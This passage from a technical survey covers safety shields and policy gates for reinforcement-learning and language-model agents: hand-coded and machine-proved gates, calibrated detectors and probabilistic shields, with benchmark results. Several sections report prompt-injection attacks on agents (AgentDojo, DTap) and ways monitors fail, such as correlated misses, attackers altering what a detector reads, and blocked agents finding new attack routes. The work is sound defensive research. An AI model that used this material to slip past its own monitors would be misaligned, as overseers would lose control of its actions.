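The idea is older than language-model agents. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, which guard reinforcement-learning agents, depend on two things that an engineer supplies: a specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For the water tank described earlier, it includes

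G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

G means "always" and X means "at the next step", where each step is one second. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and a valve that opens must stay open for two further steps. A matching clause requires a valve that closes to stay closed for just as long.

The abstraction is a simplified model of how the tank can behave. Between one and two litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to one litre flows out. The engineer needs only these bounds and does not have to know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because the agent learns that by trial and error.

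Software then turns the specification into an automaton, a machine that changes state with each event and enters an error state when an event breaks the specification. It pairs the automaton's states with the abstraction's to form the game between system and environment, which has 602 states for the tank. In each round, the environment picks an observation and the system picks an action. To find the states from which the system can stay safe forever, the software starts with all the error-free states. It removes any state in which some observation leaves no action that stays within the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield then confines the system to the remaining states. For example, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds four litres. If the valve closed earlier, three litres could drain during the three seconds without inflow.

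Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only when necessary. Like the safety proof, this proof assumes that the environment behaves as the abstraction describes. If it doesn't, the game counts as won by default, so neither proof would cover a burst pipe that drained five litres a second.

The shield also needs a source for the values it reads. In one experiment, an agent learned the Atari game Seaquest from images of the screen. The shield made the agent's submarine surface before the oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers from the simulator's internal state, not from the images. The agent broke neither rule and scored as well as it did without a shield. A car on a real street has no simulator state to supply such values. Alshiekh and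 colleagues concede that the main downside of shielding is that someone must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when, but they argue that this is unavoidable.

### One airline rule, written as code

An agent that works on a company's database is closer to the Atari submarine than to the car, because much of what its rules refer to is already recorded. *τ²-Bench* (2025) simulates customer-service tasks in which a language model talks to a customer and changes records through tools. Its airline policy forbids the agent to cancel a reservation "if any portion of the flight has already been flown" and requires it to transfer the customer to a human instead.

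In the benchmark, this rule appears only in the agent's instructions. The cancellation tool does not check it, and the policy warns the agent of this. If the model overlooks the rule, the cancellation goes through without an error message and the agent may report success. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of a small model's failures on the airline tasks were silent in this way, leaving the database wrong without producing an error.

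A hand-written extractor for the rule needs only a few lines. It takes the reservation number from the proposed call, looks up the flights in that reservation and reads each flight's status on its date. "Available", "on time" and "delayed" mean the plane has not taken off, while "flying" means it is in the air. If any flight has taken off, the code sets "flown" to 1 and the gate blocks the call. The programmer has to decide whether a plane still in the air counts as flown, and the phrase "any portion" in the rule suggests that it does. The value is then as reliable as the database, and the customer's messages cannot change it.

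The airline's full condition for cancelling is longer:

cancel ⇒ ¬flown ∧ (booked within 24 hours ∨ cancelled by airline ∨ business class ∨ (insured ∧ covered reason))

Code can read every variable except the last from the records. The insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons, but the database does not contain the customer's reason. An operator could let customers choose "illness" from a menu. That would give the code a definite value to read, but it would not show that the customer is ill.

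Reddy and colleagues wrote a gate for the cancellation rules and three more for other rules. With all four, the small model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, none of which appear in the benchmark's reference solutions. In one task, the customer states a false time to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents solved this task in all 16 attempts with the gates, but at most once in 16 without them.

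However, their baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. Code applies a mistaken definition as consistently as a correct one, so hand-written extractors also need testing against real cases.

### How many requirements code can check

Hong and colleagues wanted to know how many safety requirements resemble the one about flown flights. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of tool-using agents, and found that 85% contain no verifiable requirement. Of the 80, 49 give the agent no safety rules and rely on its common sense. In one of these, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, although it was never instructed to put safety above obedience. Another 19 give only a goal and leave the key word undefined, as in "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill". Seven contain verifiable requirements, and the remaining five were unclear.

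The researchers considered reconstructing the missing rules from the test cases but found that the cases often conflicted. In a benchmark for sales assistants, for example, the agent should refuse, for privacy reasons, to answer one question about whether a lead is qualified, but should answer another that is almost identical.

They then classified the requirements of τ²-Bench, CAR-bench (an in-car voice assistant) and MedAgentBench (an assistant for medical records). MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so they had language models generate one, partly through an automated hazard analysis. After they removed statements that were not requirements on the agent, code could enforce 93 (74%) of the remaining 126 requirements: 42 of 51 for τ²-Bench, 17 of 18 for CAR-bench and 34 of 57 for MedAgentBench.

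For most of these, code only has to check a tool call's arguments against the database before the call runs, as with the flown flight. Three other simple measures bring coverage to 95% of the enforceable requirements. Code can reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user, ask the user for confirmation instead of relying on the model to ask, and send a fixed text after certain actions. The remaining five requirements, all medical, need rules about the order of events or a record of where information has travelled.

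The 74% depends heavily on which policies the researchers chose, and the medical figure is the least certain. They did not build checks for ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements because they lacked the necessary expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

Finally, they gave agents the full policy in the prompt and ran them both with and without the checks. The table shows the share of tasks in which agents with only the prompt broke at least one enforceable requirement, and the task success rates with and without the checks.

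| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, prompt only | Task success, prompt only | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

The worst rate, 78%, came from a medical agent that faced manipulative users and wrote its own web requests instead of using specific tools. With the checks in place, the rate was necessarily zero, because the researchers counted as violations exactly what the checks block. Only the rates without the checks are informative. They may be somewhat high, because a run also counted as unsafe if the model could not supply an extra detail that a check required, such as the customer's ID. Both models are also old, and current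 ones probably break fewer rules.

Task success rose in every comparison, although on τ²-Bench the gains were too small to exclude chance. These results answer the common objection that strict gates make agents useless. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked call helps because the agent learns from the error message which requirement it was about to break and can then try something else, whereas an unguarded agent finishes with the wrong result.

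### The requirements that resist code

Of the 33 requirements that code could not enforce, 23 came from the medical policy. Hong and colleagues sort them into four kinds.

Some rules concern the agent's manner, such as a rule that a medical assistant must stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgements. No database field records whether a sentence is neutral, and a list of banned words would miss a judgement in ordinary language, such as "I wouldn't worry about that lump."

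Other rules forbid invention, such as the rule that the airline agent must not give information that neither the user nor the tools provided. Code can compare a flight number in a reply with the database, but a reply can also paraphrase, combine facts or imply something. Checking such a reply requires working out what it means and whether the sources support it.

A third group prescribes a procedure, such as getting the customer's details before asking about the trip. Code can easily enforce an order among tool calls, but these steps are questions in a conversation, which the agent can phrase in any way.

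The last kind takes common sense to apply, even though it looks precise. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. "I want compensation" is clearly a request, but "What are you going to do about this delay?" may or may not be one.

The variables in these requirements all depend on what a text means. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes a similar distinction between policies defined by meaning and policies that name actions.

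Hong and colleagues point out that an engineer can sometimes change the requirement until code can check it. To enforce the booking procedure, the engineer could split the agent in two, so that the part that asks about the trip starts only after the other part has collected the customer's details. For compensation, the gate could block the relevant tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can then determine the variable's value with certainty, but the rule has changed. The new compensation rule would turn away a customer who writes "please refund me for the delay", and it would not stop an agent from offering compensation in words without calling a tool. Where no acceptable substitute exists, Hong and colleagues recommend learned detectors, despite their remaining risk.

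### A policy with a machine-checked gate

Hand-written code can contain bugs, and so can the program that evaluates the rules. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, address the second problem by writing both the policy and the gate in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. Their policies for the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-Bench contain 45 rules in 583 lines. The gate decides on each tool call as follows:

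allow ⇔ some permit holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no prohibition applies ∧ no error occurred

Rules can refer to the past, for instance to require that the agent looked up an order before changing it. The last condition means that the gate blocks a call whenever data is missing or malformed. (The gates of Reddy and colleagues do the opposite and let the call through if their own code crashes.)

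The main theorem is that whenever the gate allows a call, the call and the history before it satisfy the policy's formal meaning, which Sankar and colleagues define separately from the program. A bug in the evaluation therefore cannot let a forbidden call through. The theorem does not show that the 45 rules express what the airline or shop wanted. A language model drafted the rules and the researchers corrected them by hand, but a mistaken rule like the baggage one would have passed every proof. The guarantee also assumes that the software between the gate and the database reports the records accurately, and that every call with consequences goes through the gate.

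The researchers tested five small and medium-sized Qwen models on 278 tasks, with two versions of the gate. The gate stopped 1,702 calls before they ran. The counts below overlap because a call can fail several rules.

| Reason for stopping the call | Calls | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | 572 | The customer had not confirmed a change, or the record belonged to someone else |
| Invalid call | 551 | A telecom agent tried to use tools on the customer's own phone |
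| Wrong order of events | 411 | The agent acted before identifying the customer |
| Forbidden by the policy | 313 | The agent tried to cancel a ticket that did not qualify |
| Wrong state | 157 | The agent requested payment of a bill that was not overdue |
| Software fault | 72 | The gate's own software could not process a price |

The total overstates the harm prevented, because many of these calls would have failed even without the gate. When Sankar and colleagues replayed the logs of 1,390 unguarded runs, they found at least 33 forbidden calls, across 28 runs, that had executed and changed something. The true number is probably higher, because the logs don't record whether the customer had agreed to a change. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate only blocked the call, and to 70.9% when it also reported which rule the call had broken. The drop to 70.9% is small enough to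 be due to chance.

A proved gate can still depend on a learned component for its inputs, as it did for customer consent. The policy requires a record that the customer confirmed the exact change. In a real shop, the customer could confirm by pressing a button. In the experiments, a language model read the conversation and filled in the confirmation, and an audit found that it sometimes did this wrongly, for example by dropping a spending limit that the customer had set.

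Sankar and colleagues also tested the gate on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Malicious instructions given directly to the agent succeeded 57.9% of the time without the gate and 5.9% with it. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had given the agents permission to read records but not to change them. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely involve changes, success stayed at 75%. Across direct and indirect attacks, 289 still succeeded, but the gate had not allowed a call that changed anything in any of them. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a manipulated diagnosis or a false statement of company policy.

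### Limits that the proponents concede

Supporters of hand-written extraction recommend it for agents with a narrow job. Hong and colleagues found verifiable rules for the agent as a whole in five benchmarks, all for narrow agents, and in none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents. An airline's assistant can do a limited number of things, so someone can go through them one by one. This is hardly possible for an assistant that controls a whole computer.

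The tools must also be limited in what they can do. A call to "cancel reservation" has one effect, but a general shell command can delete files, send data or install a program, depending on its text. Sankar and colleagues' gate stopped 2,728 such commands on DTap because it could not determine what they would do.

A programmer also needs a clearly written requirement. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports 15 gaps or ambiguities in the airline policy of τ²-Bench and two in the retail policy. For example, customers cannot change flights on a basic economy ticket, but they can upgrade any ticket to a higher cabin. The policy does not settle whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. A later revision of the benchmark allowed this in one task and refused it in another. A programmer would have to choose one answer, which would at least expose the gap.

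Language models can help turn a written policy into rules, but they need supervision. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model propose rules for the airline and retail tasks and found that 37% of the airline proposals could not work as written. In retail, the model turned the requirement to identify the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the tools that identify customers. Simple automatic checks repaired or rejected such rules. People still had to write the code for each condition, such as whether a reservation includes a flight already flown, and the checks could not establish that a condition matched the policy's meaning.

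Even a clear rule with reliable variables can be too crude for the job. Yu and colleagues protected an agent in a workplace chat with a rule that it may write only to people, channels and addresses that its user has named. The rule cut the success rate of attacks from 70.5% to zero, but it also cut the success rate on legitimate tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. Office work often means acting on something found in a message, such as summarising an article that a colleague posted. The variable "named by the user" is 0 for both the colleague's link and an attacker's link, so the rule blocks both.

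## The case for treating learned concepts as evidence with a known error rate

A middle position between trusting learned concepts and refusing them is to allow a learned concept in a rule if someone measures how often it is wrong and includes that error rate in the gate's guarantee. The guarantee then weakens from "this never happens" to something like "at most one violation in twenty gets through". That may be good enough when the risk is a marketing email sent to the wrong list, but not when a car is approaching a pedestrian.

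Ray works out the theory for an assistant that sends email and makes payments under three rules. It must never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list, it must keep each day's transfers to any one recipient within a cap, and it must send nothing after the user revokes its access. Code can check the cap exactly. If the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent Anna $450 today, the gate allows a transfer of $50 and blocks one of $60. The revocation rule needs only a yes-or-no flag. A gate can therefore enforce both rules exactly, by the enforceability theorem described earlier. Ray also proves that letting a gate make random choices or substitute actions doesn't increase the set of rules it can enforce.

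The theorem would also cover the email rule if anyone could supply the true value of "contains personal data". In practice the gate gets only a detector's score, so it can reduce missed detections only by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse.

### The trade between misses and false blocks

The gate blocks an email when its score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless emails. To test the theory, Ray uses a synthetic detector whose scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for compliant actions and on 2.5 for violations, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector is good, since it scores a violation higher than a compliant action 96% of the time. Yet a threshold that misses 5% of violations blocks 20% of compliant actions. Cutting misses to 1% raises false blocks to 43%, and cutting them to 0.1% raises false blocks to 72%.

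No gate can get below the curve through these points using only this detector's scores, even if it adds a wrapper around them. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. Blocking a given score catches some violations and stops some compliant actions. To catch as many violations as possible for a fixed number of false blocks, the gate should first block the scores that are most common among violations relative to compliant actions, then move down the ranking.

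Only new information can lower it. Ray illustrates this with 123 pairs of tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack an agent through text planted in its data. Both members of a pair have the same call and the same surrounding texts, but the instruction comes from the user in one, which makes the call authorised, and from a tool's output in the other. A detector that reads only the call can therefore do no better than chance. When the context was included, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108, so extra context helps only if the detector can use it.

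### How errors add up within a rule

Suppose a rule blocks an action only when two learned concepts are both detected, as GAVEL's phishing rule does with content creation and a request to click. If each detector independently misses 5% of cases, the rule misses 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of violations. Combining concepts with "or" increases false alarms instead. If a rule fires on any of three concepts, and each detector independently raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless inputs, the rule wrongly fires on 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of them.

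Each connective also reduces one kind of error. When neither concept is present, the "and" rule fires wrongly only if both detectors raise a false alarm, which happens 0.25% of the time. Negation swaps the two kinds of error, so in "block the payment unless the customer has agreed", a false alarm for "has agreed" lets a forbidden payment through.

Variables that code reads exactly add no error to these totals. The email rule combines "contains personal data" with "recipient is off the list". Code can check the recipient exactly because the address is on record, so a 5% miss rate for personal data gives the whole rule a 5% miss rate. This is a practical reason to use code for every variable it can extract, even in a rule that also needs a learned concept.

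Real detectors rarely err independently, especially if they share training data or read the same activations. Correlation can help the "and" rule, which misses 5% of violations if the two detectors always fail on the same inputs and 10% if they never do. Similarly, the false-alarm rate of the three-way "or" can be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

Correlated errors do the most harm when a system relies on redundant detectors. Suppose an engineer runs three detectors for the same danger and blocks when any of them fires. If each misses 5% of cases independently, all three will miss together in 0.0125% of cases, or one in 8,000. But if they find the same cases difficult, that rate can be as high as 5%, at which point the two extra detectors add only false alarms. Ray gives general bounds for a gate that blocks when any detector fires. Narrowing those bounds requires testing the detectors together on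 the same violations.

### How errors add up over time

Even with a small miss rate, the chance of at least one miss grows over a long task. If an agent attempts a violation at each of 20 steps and the gate misses 5% of them independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. If only one step in ten is a violation, on average, the chance of one getting through falls to 0.5% per step and 9.5% over 20 steps. The same detector can therefore look adequate for an agent that rarely attempts violations but inadequate for one under constant attack.

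Misses also cluster in time. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat in one video frame will probably overlook the same pedestrian in the next. If the gate misses either all 20 violations or none, the chance of at least one miss is 5% instead of 64%, but a miss then lets all 20 through. If the correlation is unknown, the chance of at least one miss can only be bounded by adding up the risks of the separate steps. This gives an upper limit of 10% when one step in ten is a violation, but 100% when every step is, which rules nothing out.

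These formulas can also be used to calculate how accurate a detector must be to meet a chosen risk limit. If errors are independent, keeping the chance of any miss below 5% over 20 violating steps requires a gate that misses at most 0.26% of violations. Ray's synthetic detector would have to block 62% of compliant actions to reach that rate. If only one step in ten is a violation, a miss rate of 2.6% is enough, and the detector would block 29% of compliant actions.

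The measured error rate is uncertain. A detector that caught all 100 violations in a test could still have a true miss rate of up to 3.6%, by the standard 95% confidence interval for such counts. At that rate, it would have a 52% chance of missing at least one of 20 independent violating steps.

### Choosing a threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold that keeps misses below a chosen rate, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. The engineer scores *n* held-out violations. For a target miss rate of δ, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)δ rounded down.

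For example, 99 violations and a 5% target give *k* = 5, so the gate blocks anything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest violation. The 99 scores divide the scale into 100 gaps. If the next violation comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to land in any gap, and the gate misses it only if the score lands in one of the lowest five. The chance of a miss is therefore 5% however good or bad the detector is, but a bad detector causes more false blocks.

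This argument rests on exchangeability, which means that the new violation and the 99 old ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. It fails if the violations in use differ from those in the test, as when the engineer calibrated on English emails and the assistant now writes in Spanish. The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so one set of 99 may produce a gate that misses 3% of violations and another a gate that misses 7%. The average also combines all kinds of violations, so a gate could meet its target while missing nearly every leaked medical record.

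The method needs at least 19 violations for a 5% target. With 18, the calculation gives 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero. No score is then low enough to serve as the threshold, and the only rule that meets the target is to block every action. For a 5% risk over a whole task of 20 steps, Ray divides the target by 20, which raises the minimum to 399 violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this division. The engineer takes the lowest-scoring violation from each task, because a threshold that catches it also catches the others, and 19 tasks can then be enough. This approach requires exchangeability between whole tasks.

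### What calibration cost in Ray's experiments

Ray calibrated 23 detectors on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals that an attacker had planted. Most of the detectors were general language models asked to rate the risk from 0 to 100. Ray repeatedly split the instructions in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other.

At a 5% target for missed violations, all 23 calibrated gates blocked everything, because that target requires at least 19 violations for calibration and only half of the 35 were used. At 10%, the gate based on Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of ordinary requests. At 20%, it missed 14%, but there were so few test cases that the true rate could plausibly have been 26%. Testing the 23 gates at four targets each gave 92 results. In 24 of them the gate blocked everything,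 and in another 26 the data showed with reasonable confidence that the miss rate was within the target. In the remaining 42, the measured miss rate met the target but the margin of error extended above it.

These figures probably make calibration look worse than it needs to be. The detectors saw only the instructions, without the preceding conversation, and some of the attackers' goals look innocent out of context. Many of the models were also small, and stronger ones now exist. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter detector separated violations from compliant actions almost perfectly. With a 10% target, it missed 6% of the violations and blocked only 3% of the compliant calls. The set is tiny, but it illustrates that a rule can carry a certificate and still block few compliant actions if the detector is good at the particular distinction the rule needs. A model labelled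 a "guardrail" isn't necessarily good at that distinction. Llama Guard 3, which was built to recognise harmful content, flagged 85% of the violations among the 60 tool calls but only 54% of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo.

These error rates are for ordinary violations. An attacker who can alter the text a detector reads can raise its miss rate well above the calibrated rate.

### When blocking changes what the agent does next

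An agent blocked by a gate may stop, find a harmless alternative or try something worse. Ray proves that no amount of data from runs without a gate can show which it will do. Two agents may behave identically and get identical detector scores when nothing blocks them, but after a block, one gives up while the other proposes a new violation and so needs a stricter gate.

Ray therefore also ran a small agent based on Qwen2.5-7B through 949 AgentDojo episodes with planted attacks, once without a gate and once with each of two gates.

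| Gate | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 949 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter detector | 4 of 949 | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter detector, higher threshold | 30 of 949 | 12% | 24.3% |

The strict gate clearly reduced attacks, but only by stopping most of what the agent tried to do. In the office-work part of the benchmark, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut completed tasks from 26% to 16%. The lenient gate interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was so small that it could be due to chance.

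In a repeat on 389 episodes, Ray matched each gated run with an ungated run of the same task. The strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with the gate in place. The lenient gate prevented 29 attacks, and 22 others succeeded only with it in place. Blocking a call had led the agent to take different actions, some of which resulted in a successful attack.

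A gate that uses its record of blocked proposals can block fewer compliant ones than a fixed threshold does at the same overall risk. In a two-step model that Ray solved exactly, a blocked agent makes a second proposal, and the detector gives every second proposal the same score. But the second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked one looked dangerous, and 2% of the time if it looked harmless. To keep the overall risk at 5%, a gate that uses this history blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per episode, while the best fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

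### Keeping a guarantee when the gate changes the situation

The same problem arises with vehicles, because a shield that restricts a vehicle's actions changes where it goes and therefore which images its network sees. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated robot that stands in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A network uses camera images to estimate which of 15 possible states, defined by position and heading, the robot is in. Conformal calibration makes the network return a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

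If the network's set of possible states includes both being on the line and being to the left of it, the shield rules out steering further left. When the set contains states that call for opposite corrections, no action may be left and the robot is stuck. Demanding more confidence makes the sets larger, so the robot fails less often but gets stuck more. Scarbro and colleagues had hoped to prove that each permitted action is safe with the calibrated probability, but could not because the calibration data come from an agent without the shield, which visits a different mix of states. They suggest collecting new data with the shielded agent and recalibrating repeatedly, but leave this to future work.

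In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) avoid the problem by measuring errors separately for each true state. A new driving policy may make a car drive at dusk more often, but it does not change how often the detector fails at dusk. For each state, they use the test counts to calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each possible network output. The shield uses these intervals and a model of how the system moves to track how likely each state is.

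Their worked example has two states, which could be "road clear" and "pedestrian ahead". Suppose the probability that the road is clear lies between 0.4 and 0.6 before the next image. The detector reports "clear" 70–90% of the time when the road is clear, and 20–40% of the time when it isn't. If it now reports "clear", the lowest probability consistent with these ranges is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

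and the highest is 0.87. The shield decides by the lower figure. If the rule demands a probability of at least 0.6 that driving on is safe, the car must wait, even though most values in the range would let it go.

The resulting guarantee covers a limited number of steps and weakens with each step. If every permitted action is acceptable with probability at least 0.95, and acceptable actions always keep the system safe, then the system stays safe for 20 steps with probability at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The real system may do much better than this lower bound.

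Neither approach worked well on the taxiway task, because the network's outputs were too ambiguous. At the settings with the fewest failures, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, so only 2% ended safely. The interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, the outputs almost identified the true state, and every shield that Scarbro and Mangal tried kept 97–99% of runs safe.

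### Shields when the dynamics are uncertain

The interval shield assumes that the engineer knows how the system moves and only has to estimate the errors of perception. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the labels of states as given and estimates from samples how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Its shield guarantees, with a chosen confidence in the data such as 95%, that the probability of ever breaking the rule stays below a set limit, whatever permitted strategy the agent learns.

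The shield has a risk budget. Suppose 10% remains, and an action may lead to an icy junction where even the best driving carries a 30% risk. The road is otherwise safe. If the samples put the chance of reaching the junction between 10% and 30%, the worst-case risk is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and the shield allows the action. If the range extends to 40%, the worst-case risk is 12%, and the shield blocks it. More samples narrow the range and so permit more actions. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, their shield is as permissive as this kind of worst-case guarantee allows.

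In simulated tasks, these robust shields kept violations within the limit. Shields that used the single most likely estimate often exceeded it when samples were few, although they earned good rewards. However, the robust method can be too cautious to use. On a slippery variant of the game Pacman, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The guarantee of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also takes the state labels as given, so it covers unexpected events on the road but not detector errors, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow.

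### Probabilistic logic shields

A detector's probability can also enter a rule directly, without a threshold. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use such probabilities to change how often an agent chooses each action. The agent's policy assigns every action *a* a probability π(*a*). A logic program combines the detector's outputs with the safety rules to compute the probability that *a* is safe. The shielded policy is

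π⁺(*a*) = π(*a*) × P(safe | *a*) / P(safe)

where P(safe) is the average safety of the original policy. Actions that are safer than average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

In the researchers' example, a car's network assigns probability 0.8 to an obstacle ahead, 0.2 to one on the left and 0.5 to one on the right. Accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If steering into an obstacle always causes a crash, and braking or doing nothing never does, the original policy is safe with probability 0.52. Reweighting changes the policy as follows.

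| Action | Original policy | Probability of being safe | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 50% | 28% | 27% |
| Steer right | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| Steer left | 10% | 80% | 15% |
| Brake | 10% | 100% | 19% |
| Do nothing | 10% | 100% | 19% |

The chance of a safe action rises from 52% to 68%. Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a policy less safe by the program's own estimate. But accelerating, which will probably cause a crash, is still the most likely single action. A policy that always accelerates would not change, because there is no alternative to shift probability to. The method lowers risk without setting a limit on it, so it isn't a gate in the strict sense. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that with perfect sensors, and rules that contain no probabilities of their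 own, every action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe. In that case the method works like an ordinary shield.

The calculation also assumes that the network's probabilities are accurate. If obstacles are present in 95% of the cases where the network outputs a probability of 0.8, accelerating is safe only 14.5% of the time. The program treats the readings as independent unless its author writes the dependencies into the rules.

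Yang and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of three simple games. Detectors identified the dangers in images with over 99% accuracy. The researchers compared an agent without a shield, one with a conventional shield that rounds each detector's output to 0 or 1, and one using their own method, which also penalizes unsafe policies during training. The table shows cumulative safety violations during training, scaled separately for each task.

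| Task | No shield | Rounded readings | Probabilistic shield and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Yang and colleagues' other results cast doubt on their conclusion that rounding harms safety even with very accurate detectors. With perfect readings, where rounding loses nothing, the conventional shield did about as badly on most tasks (e.g. 0.58 on the second Stars task and 0.84 on the first racing task). Much of the advantage seems to come from the training method. When the researchers removed the penalty but kept the probabilistic shield, violations rose on four of the six tasks and hardly changed on the two Pacman tasks.

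Many of the remaining violations happened because the shields didn't look far enough ahead. The racing shield checks for grass beside the car but ignores the car's speed. In Pacman, looking three steps ahead instead of one cut violations from 0.82 to 0.57. A fourth step made the program so large that evaluating it took 27 seconds, compared with 0.66 for three steps.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by learning from experience how likely a whole stretch of behaviour, such as driving to the next junction, is to stay safe. On a simulated city map, this reduced violations by 87% compared with an unshielded agent that chose among the same stretches. But they assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, so their experiment did not test fallible concepts. With a real detector, the method would multiply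 the safety probabilities of successive steps as if their errors were independent. The errors are not independent when the same pedestrian in the same dark coat appears in every frame.

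## Does a concept score carry its own concept and nothing else?

Any extra information in a concept score hardly matters when a gate rounds each score to 0 or 1 and applies a formula that a person wrote, but it matters a great deal for a proof about a learned label predictor. The proof covers only inputs of 0 and 1, while soft concepts have values like 0.6 and 0.9.

Suppose a company trains a driving model on recordings from a city where cars may turn right at a red light. Every image shows a red light. Half are labeled "stop" because the driver waited, and half are labeled "go" because the driver turned. The model has no concept for a permitted turn. Because joint training rewards correct final answers, the encoder can learn to score "red light" at 0.9 when the driver waited and at 0.6 when the driver turned. A label predictor that outputs "stop" above 0.75 and "go" below it is then always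 right on these images. When a checker sets "red light" to 1, the predictor outputs "stop", so the proof succeeds. On the road, the predictor receives 0.6 at a red light and outputs "go".

Accuracy figures would not reveal the problem. Both scores lie above 0.5, so the concept counts as correctly detected in every image.

### Leakage in bits

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(*y*) is the uncertainty about a label *y* before anyone has looked at anything else, and the mutual information I(*a*, *y*) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once *a* is known. For a concept with true value *c*ᵢ and score *ĉ*ᵢ, concept-to-label leakage is

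CTLᵢ = max( 0, I(*ĉ*ᵢ, *y*) / H(*y*) − I(*c*ᵢ, *y*) / H(*y*) )

In the example, two equally common labels give an entropy of one bit. The true value of "red light" is always 1, so it removes none of the uncertainty about the label, while the score removes all of it. Leakage is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible value. If the model rounds at 0.5, both 0.6 and 0.9 become 1, so the rounded value removes no uncertainty and leakage falls to 0. The label predictor can then no longer distinguish the two kinds of image and is right only half the time. The formula replaces negative differences with zero because they occur when a score is less informative than the true concept, which means the score is badly learned, a different fault from leakage.

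A score can also contain information about other concepts. Leakage between concepts *i* and *j* is

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(*ĉ*ᵢ, *ĉ*ⱼ) / √(H(*ĉ*ᵢ) H(*ĉ*ⱼ)) − I(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ) / √(H(*c*ᵢ) H(*c*ⱼ)) )

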